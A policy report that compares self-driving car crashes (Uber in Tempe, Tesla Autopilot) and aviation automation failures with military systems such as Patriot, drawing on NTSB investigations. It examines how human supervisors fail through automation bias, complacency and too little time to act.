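# What Self-Driving and Aviation Automation Failures Teach About AI in Military Decisions

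## Automated decisions and the people who supervise them

Automation means giving a machine work that would otherwise require a person to observe, judge and act. Airliners have flown on autopilot for decades, cars that steer and brake for themselves have used public roads since the 2010s, and the United States has had air-defence systems that can fire without a human command since the 1980s. In nearly all of these, a person is responsible for watching the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong. But the machine often decides before the person could have checked its decision, so it is unclear what the supervision achieves.

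*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an ARI policy paper on autonomous weapons, argues that human supervisors add very little in combat because short decision times and misplaced trust turn them into rubber stamps. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) made a modest case for keeping a supervisor anyway, while granting that the person may notice a failure only after it has happened. Someone who can't stop the first wrong shot may still stop the second, whereas a faulty weapon with nobody watching could go on firing until it ran out of ammunition. On this view, a supervisor limits damage but shouldn't be relied on to prevent it. Which account is more accurate depends on the stage at which the supervisor can intervene and how much time there is to do it.

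### One decision loop, on the road and in an air-defence battery

All these machines run a decision loop, a cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting that repeats while they are on. In the interpreting step, the software classifies an object and then predicts its behavior.

A car driving itself at night approaches someone crossing the road. Its cameras and radar, and on many driverless cars a laser range-finder (lidar), measure the surroundings. Software groups the measurements into objects and labels each one, for example as a pedestrian or a vehicle. It predicts each object's path over the next few seconds, chooses whether to brake, steer or carry on, and sends the command to the brakes or the wheel. None of these steps requires the driver's approval. The driver can intervene only at the end, by braking or steering, and has to judge from the car's behaviour whether the earlier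 steps went well. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels about 31 metres for every second the driver takes to judge and respond.

Errors can enter at any of these steps. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) sorted self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 by cause. Missed detections accounted for 10 per cent and planning mistakes for 7 per cent. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected behaviour by another road user. The remaining half were "possible false detections", in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist and the vehicle behind runs into it. This last figure is based on how often other vehicles hit these cars from behind, which also happens in about 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes, so some of the cars may have braked for a good reason.

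The US Army's Patriot battery combines radar, a control station and launchers to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. When the radar picks up an object, the computer opens a track, a record of the object's position, motion and assigned identity. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the software, or the operator in manual mode, then classifies the track as friend, unknown or hostile. The classification is based on the object's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The computer also projects where the object is heading.

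*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the Patriot system in semi-automatic mode will not fire until the operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. In either mode, the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

On paper, the air-defence operator has more ways to intervene than the driver. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of these systems, still thinks automatic mode offers too few; he calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". The operator is also less able to check the computer's judgement, because a driver can compare it with the view through the windscreen, while the operator looks at a symbol that the same computer has drawn from the same radar returns. The operator has to find grounds for doubt elsewhere, such as in a radio call, a flight plan or a sense of what an enemy would plausibly do.

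On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites. Scharre uses the story as evidence for keeping people in the process, and it is good evidence for cases like Petrov's, where the person has minutes to decide and knowledge that no sensor supplied. If he had lacked either, it is hard to see what he would have added.

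### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe the supervisor's place in this cycle. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. With a human on the loop, a person can only stop the action, as in Patriot's automatic mode. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the cycle once the machine is running. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area and attacks radars it finds there.

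These labels describe a person's authority over a system but not the time available to use it. Scharre's measure of risk, damage potential, is the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. It grows with the hazard of the task, the speed of the system and the delay before correction. Supervision is therefore useful only if a person can notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out within the time budget, which is the interval between the first usable warning and the last moment at which a human action can still change the outcome. Experiments on attention and reaction time have measured how long these steps take. When they take longer than the time budget, a person on the loop is in practice out of it. Scharre calls a steering wheel "merely the illusion of control" for an inattentive driver in fast, dense traffic, although it is useful to an alert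 driver in a slow car.

People supervising automated systems also fail when they have enough time. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, such as a driver who doesn't brake because the car sounded no warning. It also produces errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output, such as an operator who authorises a shot at a friendly aircraft because the system identifies it as a missile. Neither kind of error requires artificial intelligence. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was wrong.

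Automation complacency is the decline in a supervisor's watchfulness when a system seldom fails, as when a driver starts answering email after months without an incident. More reliable systems fail less often, but they are also likely to make supervisors less watchful and so less able to catch the rare failure.

A handover is the transfer of control from the machine to a human, for example when an autopilot disconnects and the pilots must fly by hand. Designers sometimes use handovers to cover gaps in the software. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran the autonomy programme at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admitted in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* that engineers who cannot solve a problem in software return control to the person, who may have no chance of success. The alternative is a fallback state, which the system enters when it cannot continue safely. A driverless car stops, for example,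 and an air-defence battery holds fire. Stopping a car usually does little harm, but holding fire can be deadly if the incoming missile is real.

More human involvement is not always safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots are instructed in the flight manual to stay out of the loop during a catapult launch from a carrier. The computer sets the aircraft's attitude more reliably than a pilot can, and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. But this is a narrow, well-understood task with no enemy to identify, and the example applies less as tasks become more ambiguous.

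### What the machine is for, and how it works

Cars that behave alike on a clear road can leave the person inside with very different responsibilities. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible. SAE, an engineering standards body, classes this as Level 2. An automated driving system is meant to perform the whole driving task within set conditions, such as the streets of one city. Between them is Level 3, where the car drives but may prompt the person to take over. Cummings disputes whether anything on the road should be called self-driving, since the companies keep remote staff who interpret difficult scenes or take control. She has a point about the marketing, but the distinction still matters because a remote helper who answers questions is not doing the job of a driver who must notice trouble unprompted.

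A similar distinction applies to weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. The official definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override. By that wording, Patriot is an autonomous weapon in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. The term is used more loosely elsewhere, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that it has no settled meaning. Another Just Security essay divides an attack into separate tasks, including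 tracking, identifying, aiming and selecting, and a machine may do some of these while a person does the rest.

A decision-support system sorts intelligence and proposes targets or actions for a human to approve. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief compares two Ukrainian systems. Octopus, an interceptor drone, can destroy incoming Russian drones without anyone approving each intercept. Avengers analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every fifty seconds. People then validate the targets and allocate the munitions. The piece warns that validation at this volume could exist in name only, in which case the system would in effect be choosing the targets. The figure alone cannot settle whether this happens, since much depends on how many analysts share the work and how often they reject a proposal.

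Machines also differ in how they reach an output. Rule-based automation follows instructions written by engineers, such as marking a track hostile if its speed and heading meet certain criteria. A learned classifier is a neural network that learns patterns from large sets of examples, so nobody has written down the rule it applies. Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn in broadly the same way but produce text, images or plans. Cummings says that the vast majority of AI in weapons is still rule-based, though militaries are working hard to add the other kinds. Her evidence against generative models comes largely from GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and has little bearing on the systems of 2026.

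Learned classifiers fail in ways that people find hard to anticipate. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which neural networks identified images that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Knowing what confuses human eyes gives a supervisor little help in predicting such errors. Software built from written rules can also surprise its users. The onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters failed when the aircraft crossed the international date line, a case the testers had missed. Scharre also reports that rigorous checking has in some cases reduced errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would still contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors.

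Only some of the failures discussed here involved machine learning, so it can't be what they have in common. Uber's test car in Tempe, Tesla's Autopilot, and the driverless cars of Cruise and Waymo all relied on learned perception. The targeting software used in the 2026 war with Iran appears to have done so too, and it is the only case that may also have involved generative models. The other cases involved no machine learning in the decisions at issue: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the loss of Air France Flight 447, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and the mistaken attacks by the US cruisers Vincennes and Gettysburg, which carried the Navy's Aegis combat system. Patriot's automatic mode took its firing logic from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s.

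### Why the evidence is largely civilian

Militaries seldom publish their failures. The Army ran a lengthy internal investigation after the Patriot shootdowns, but outsiders know the episode largely through an advisory board's published summary and Hawley's writing. Civilian accidents are better documented. Airliners carry flight recorders, and public agencies publish their findings. In the United States, companies that put automated vehicles on public roads must report crashes that happen while the automation is engaged. Cummings credits the sharing of accident reports with fixing many of the problems that automation brought to airliners in the 1990s, and criticises car companies for not sharing what they learn.

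Accident files are biased because they record only the occasions when supervision failed. No one files a report when a driver brakes in time, so researchers can use the files to learn how supervisors fail, but not to estimate how often they do.

Several specialists have extended the comparison to weapons. Scharre compared Air France 447 with Patriot in 2016, and the Breaking Defense article added Tesla at his suggestion. Hawley applied the lessons of Patriot to pilots and to the drivers of future self-driving cars. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that she had seen military aircraft accidents involving misunderstandings between human and machine, and she now draws on the experience with cars to argue about weapons. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared aviation, cars and weapons.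 Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be, because Hawley commented on Scharre's report, Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's, and Kahn and colleagues repeat Hawley's judgement that Patriot crews had ceded control to the machine.

Kahn and colleagues also offer the most useful way to sort the causes, which is by user, design and organisation. User causes are what a person knows about the system and how far he or she trusts it, as with Tesla's drivers. Design causes include the controls and the way the system shows what it is doing, which they illustrate by contrasting Airbus and Boeing cockpits. Organisational causes include training, procedures and doctrine. Here they compare the Army's Patriot crews with the Navy's Aegis crews, who use similar automation but have very different habits.

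The categories overlap. A driver may misunderstand a car because of the manufacturer's advertising, and a pilot's confusion may begin with a training syllabus. A larger gap for this report is that Kahn and colleagues exclude time pressure, workload and stress from their paper, though they concede that these can make automation bias worse. A driver at speed or a battery crew under missile attack may have too little time for training or design to help.

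## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

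The system did all the driving, but only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Vasquez was on the loop and could take over at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. Uber's rules required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake pedal.

The car's sensors worked. A radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, and the system tracked her until the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The failure therefore lay in the later steps of the decision loop, beginning with how the software interpreted the measurements.

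### How the software classified her

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence of labels and predicted paths from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; outside the car's path |
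| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left; outside the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane; outside the car's path |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left; outside the car's path |
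| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane; fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane; fully in its path |

The car slowed slightly towards the end for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

The software based each prediction on an object's goal (what that kind of object usually does in that place) and its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded this history. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no known speed, although she had been walking across the road for several seconds. The radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software was no longer using that estimate 0.4 seconds later, when the lidar registered her as an unknown object.

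The lost history doesn't fully explain the errors, because the predictions at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact were also wrong, even though the label had stayed the same long enough for a little history to build up. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and a few tenths of a second of sideways movement evidently did not outweigh this assumption. It assumed that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way.

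Even the correct label would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only if the label stayed the same. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published shortly before the final report, went further, stating that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB is not entirely consistent on this point. One passage says the pedestrian label was missing because there was no crosswalk, while the later analysis says the system could identify pedestrians but did not expect that they might cross there.

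People do cross the road there. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away, and a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing. Uber knew that people jaywalk and trained its operators for it, but left jaywalking out of the software. The training took place on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers.

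### Action suppression

Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and the software planned a path around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that path was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity), or a change in braking force more abrupt than a set limit. In an emergency, the software withheld the planned braking for one second, a pause called action suppression, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The pause also gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not signal that the pause had begun.

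After the pause, the software calculated whether braking within the limits could still prevent the crash. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and started to slow down gradually. It would not brake hard merely to soften an impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because the experimental software might react to nonexistent hazards with extreme manoeuvres. The rule against braking to soften an impact seems to follow from the same worry and from a decision to leave emergencies to the operator. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in such situations. As a result, the software would brake at 0.71 g for a hazard that required it, but for a slightly more urgent one it did nothing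 for a second and then, if a crash had become unavoidable, only slowed gently.

### What earlier braking would have achieved

A car's stopping distance equals its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. The calculation below assumes that the brakes immediately reach 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking that Uber's software allowed. At 44.3 miles an hour, or 19.8 metres per second, the car needs 19.8² ÷ (2 × 7), or 28 metres, to stop. The speeds and the first distance come from the NTSB, and the other two distances are estimates based on the recorded speeds.

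| Braking begins | Speed | Distance to the point of impact | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | 44.3 mph | 107 m | 28 m | Stops about 79 m short |
| 2.6 seconds before impact | 44.6 mph | about 49 m | 28 m | Stops about 20 m short |
| 1.2 seconds before impact | 43.2 mph | about 22 m | 27 m | Hits her at about 18 mph |

The first row relies on hindsight, since 5.6 seconds before impact Herzberg was still in the turning lanes near the central reservation and few drivers would have braked hard for her. The second row is a fairer test, because by 2.6 seconds before impact she had been in the neighbouring traffic lane for over a second and the system had been detecting her for three seconds.

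In the third row, the car hits Herzberg at less than half the actual speed and with about a fifth of the energy. But brakes take time to reach full force, and Uber's limit on abrupt braking meant its software would have needed 1.4 seconds. With this limit included, the car still stops about 7 metres short of her if it starts braking 2.6 seconds before impact, but hits her at more than 30 miles an hour if it starts at 1.2 seconds. Removing action suppression alone would therefore have made little difference, because most of the chance to save Herzberg was lost before the pause began, while the software was changing its labels for her.

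At 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in the remaining 22 metres required about 0.85 g. That exceeded Uber's braking limit, but Tempe police found that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road, so on paper the crash was still just avoidable. One second later, the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg, and stopping would have taken more than 4 g, which no road car can produce.

### Volvo's own emergency brakes

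The XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, Volvo's systems could not run alongside Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake unit also could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

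Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no action from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 runs because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, but an independent test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, gives it some support. Thatcham repeated the scenario on a closed track with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

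The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its functions. The technical conflict between Uber's and Volvo's systems was real, but Uber had resolved it by December 2018 by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands.

### The operator

Because the software was withholding braking and Volvo's system was off, only Vasquez could have stopped the car. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before the impact. She looked up again with about one second left, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

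Vasquez was looking down for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status, but its data show no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging application on a company phone on her knee (Newsday, 2023). If they were right, Uber's work messaging contributed to the distraction, though her eyes were off the road in either account.

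Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". In footage from the forward-facing camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which seems to support this account. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much better lit than it appears in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the car slowly could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 194 metres away.

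An attentive driver would have had enough time to stop, though not much to spare. The NTSB judged that such a driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, given that drivers in a bend don't usually scan beyond their own lane. The estimate is somewhat cautious because it sets aside 2.1 seconds for the stop itself, as if a braking car reached Herzberg as quickly as one travelling at full speed.

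Uber had made such a lapse more likely to go unnoticed. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made logging easier, gave both jobs to the driver and used the spare staff to run more cars. This removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to the phone. The remaining operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to log events.

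Supervisors could check the inward-facing video but seldom did, and usually only because someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the rest. The figure is a poor guide to how common phone use was among the 254 operators in Tempe, because nobody sampled them systematically. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times and received an award for her performance.

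### Findings, repairs and prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine.

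Visual Expert, a commentator's website, objects that the NTSB's probable cause contradicts the agency's own analysis, which found that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The two are in tension, which reflects a wider tendency to blame the nearest operator. But the fact that people monitor automation poorly does not excuse streaming a programme at the wheel. The NTSB called the distraction deliberate and also "a typical effect of automation complacency", and both descriptions can be true. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice-chairman, thought Uber had been complacent too, arguing in a concurring statement that it had dropped the second operator because everything was going so well.

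Uber stopped all public-road testing the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and quadrupled the limit on how abruptly the car could brake. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and accounted for the possibility that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation shows that Uber had fixed this fault, but because Uber already knew the details of the crash, it doesn't show that the software would handle an unfamiliar case.

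Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber (Krisher and Dazio, 2022). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that putting her in the car alone had made a crash a matter of time.

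### False alarms and the supervisor

Any detector that works from imperfect evidence will sometimes respond to a hazard that isn't there (a false alarm) and sometimes fail to respond to a real one (a miss). With the same sensors and software, changing how readily it responds reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Action suppression made this tradeoff by delaying the car's response for a second. A phantom obstacle might disappear from the data in that time, preventing a violent stop, but the car also lost a second whenever the obstacle was real.

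Uber had reason to fear false alarms. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. As with the Californian crashes of 2023, the figures don't show how often needless braking was the cause. The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying braking might be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It objected to combining the delay with a design that didn't try to soften impacts, when so little other protection remained.

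The balance between the two errors also depends on the quality of the evidence. Keeping Herzberg's tracking history would have helped the software recognise a real crossing without making it more likely to brake for hazards that weren't there. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. The result might not hold at 45. The balance is even harder to get right in air defence, where real attacks are rare.

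Uber's design relied on Vasquez to catch what the system missed. Her training had covered the system's limitations, but on the night of the crash nothing in the car indicated that it was detecting an object it could not identify, or that it was withholding the brakes. IEEE Spectrum reported that the car alerted the driver when action suppression began, but the final report contradicts this. An alert at that point would probably have come too late anyway. Nineteen minutes earlier, Vasquez had taken three seconds to take control after the car signalled that the automation was disengaging.

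To be useful, a warning would have had to come while the system was still changing its classification of the object. But if a car sounds a chime for every object it can't identify, the operator will hear many false alarms and learn to ignore them. A designer who tunes a machine to give fewer false alarms is therefore relying on the operator to catch more of the real hazards, and needs to establish that a person can do so in the time left. The operator also has to know which hazards the machine will leave to her. Vasquez's car was quiet and drove smoothly, so she could not tell from its behavior whether the road was empty or the system had suppressed an alarm.

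## Tesla Autopilot and the inattentive driver

Uber paid and trained Vasquez to watch its car, while Tesla leaves a similar job to anyone who buys one of its cars and switches on Autopilot. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system with two main functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles an hour near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's data showed no sign that any system had detected the truck. Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound and the emergency brakes did not engage.

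No part of the car had malfunctioned. Tesla had designed the warning and emergency braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing it. The brakes could also respond to an object that the software couldn't classify, but only if the camera and the radar both detected it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked several other manufacturers, and none had designed the emergency brakes on its cars up to the 2016 model year for crossing traffic. NHTSA concluded in 2017 that Tesla's crash-avoidance systems had no defect.

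That left the driver to prevent the crash. A crest in the road limited his view to 345 metres, or 10.4 seconds at his speed. A witness said the truck began to turn only after the Tesla had come over the crest, so he had somewhat less time than that to react. At the braking rate used for Uber's car in the previous section, the Tesla needed about 78 metres to stop, so he could have started braking as late as roughly 2.4 seconds before the impact and still stopped in time. He neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. Investigators never established what he was doing instead of watching the road.

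Investigators did establish that the driver had rarely touched the wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. A message telling him to hold the wheel appeared seven times, and six of those times a chime followed. The second, louder chime never sounded. This version of the software let drivers restart the warning sequence any number of times by touching the wheel, and at one point this driver went nearly six minutes without touching it.

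The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways that traffic can enter only by ramps, and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The car enforced neither rule. The driver was able to use Autopilot first on a two-lane road with no central divider, and then on the highway where he died, which had side roads and crossing traffic. Tesla's software classed that highway as "preferred" and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph.

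The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's over-reliance on automation, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed to that over-reliance. It asked six manufacturers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to develop better ways of detecting whether drivers are engaged. Tesla had already shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel in September 2016, and had begun temporarily locking drivers out of Autopilot after three alerts. By early 2020, Tesla was the only one of the six that had not formally replied to the NTSB.

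### Mountain View, 2018

Five days after the crash in Tempe, a Tesla Model X on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was on his way to work. The barrier stood at the end of a gore, the paved triangle between a highway and an exit lane. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives the sequence:

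| Seconds before impact | Distance to the barrier | What the car did | Alert | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | More than 170 m | Followed another car at about 65 mph | None | No braking |
| 5.9 | 171 m | Steered left, towards the gore | None | No hands detected |
| 3.9 | 114 m | Lost the car ahead and began accelerating from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75 | None | No hands detected |
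| 0 | 0 m | Hit the barrier at 71 mph | None | No braking or steering |

The line on the right side of the gore was worn. Tesla's engineers thought that Autosteer had probably lost track of the lane briefly or followed a stronger line on the left. The NTSB could not determine whether low sun had affected the camera. Again, the collision warning and emergency brakes were not designed to detect the object ahead, a metal crash cushion that an earlier collision had crushed. The driver would probably have survived if California had replaced the cushion in time.

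The car sped up when the danger was greatest because its software treated the road ahead as clear. Cruise control had been holding the car back behind slower traffic, and once the software no longer detected a vehicle ahead, it resumed the speed the driver had chosen, as it was designed to do. The same thing had happened two months earlier in Culver City, California, when the car in front of a Tesla on Autopilot changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck, and the Tesla sped up and hit the truck.

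At the same braking rate, the driver in Mountain View could have braked as late as about two seconds before impact and still stopped short of the barrier. He therefore had roughly four seconds to react after the wheel first moved the wrong way. Judging by the car's records, this was probably enough time for him when he was paying attention. On 27 February and 19 March the car had steered left in what appears to be the same place, and each time he corrected it within two seconds. After the second incident he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

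On the day of the crash, a strategy game was open on the driver's phone, and the phone was using about as much data as online play requires. Logs show that the game was active during his commute every day that week. His wife said he never played while driving, and the logs can't show whether he was holding the phone. The NTSB judged that the game had most likely distracted him.

### Steering torque and eye-tracking cameras

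Both cars monitored the driver's attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force a hand applies to the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a set time, the car showed a message. In the Mountain View car, the first chime sounded 15 seconds after the message, and another sounded 10 seconds later. If the driver still did nothing, the car would turn on its hazard lights and stop in its lane, Autopilot's fallback state.

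The sensor makes both kinds of error described in the previous section. It may detect no torque from a driver who is watching the road with his fingertips resting on the rim, and so trigger an unnecessary alert. If a driver holds the wheel while reading a phone, the sensor registers torque and he gets no alert. In Mountain View the sensor detected the driver's hands for 57 per cent of the final minute, so by Tesla's measure he was engaged for most of it. Adjusting the volume or another control on the wheel also reset the timer.

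A group of collisions with emergency vehicles provides better evidence of the mismatch. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that NHTSA had data from 11 crashes in which the car detected hands on the wheel but the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert before the final minute, and four of those nine gave none at all.

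Autopilot was also slow to warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel. At the time of the fatal Mountain View crash, it allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel when the car was following another vehicle on a divided highway, and the driver had received no alert in the 15 minutes before the crash. By 2020 Tesla had cut the interval to 10 seconds at 90 miles an hour, but a car at that speed covers a quarter of a mile in 10 seconds. NHTSA had found that most crashes leave the driver less than three seconds to see the danger and respond. Tesla could be stricter where the law required it, and told the NTSB that its European cars met United Nations rules calling for a visual warning after 15 seconds at most.

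The alternative is a camera aimed at the driver. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 had a small one on the steering column that used infrared light to follow the driver's head, and other manufacturers were developing systems that track the eyes. Because driving depends mainly on sight, a camera measures attention much more directly than a torque sensor does, and the system can prompt a driver soon after he looks away. NHTSA research found that a prompt after two seconds of inattention kept drivers more attentive than a prompt after seven. But a camera that follows only the head could miss a driver who lowers his eyes, and no camera can detect whether a person facing the road is thinking about it. Tesla later began using a cabin camera alongside the torque sensor.

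### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

In August 2021, NHTSA opened a new investigation after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. The agency examined whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive, a different question from the one it had answered in 2017. It had broader powers than the NTSB, which can only recommend changes.

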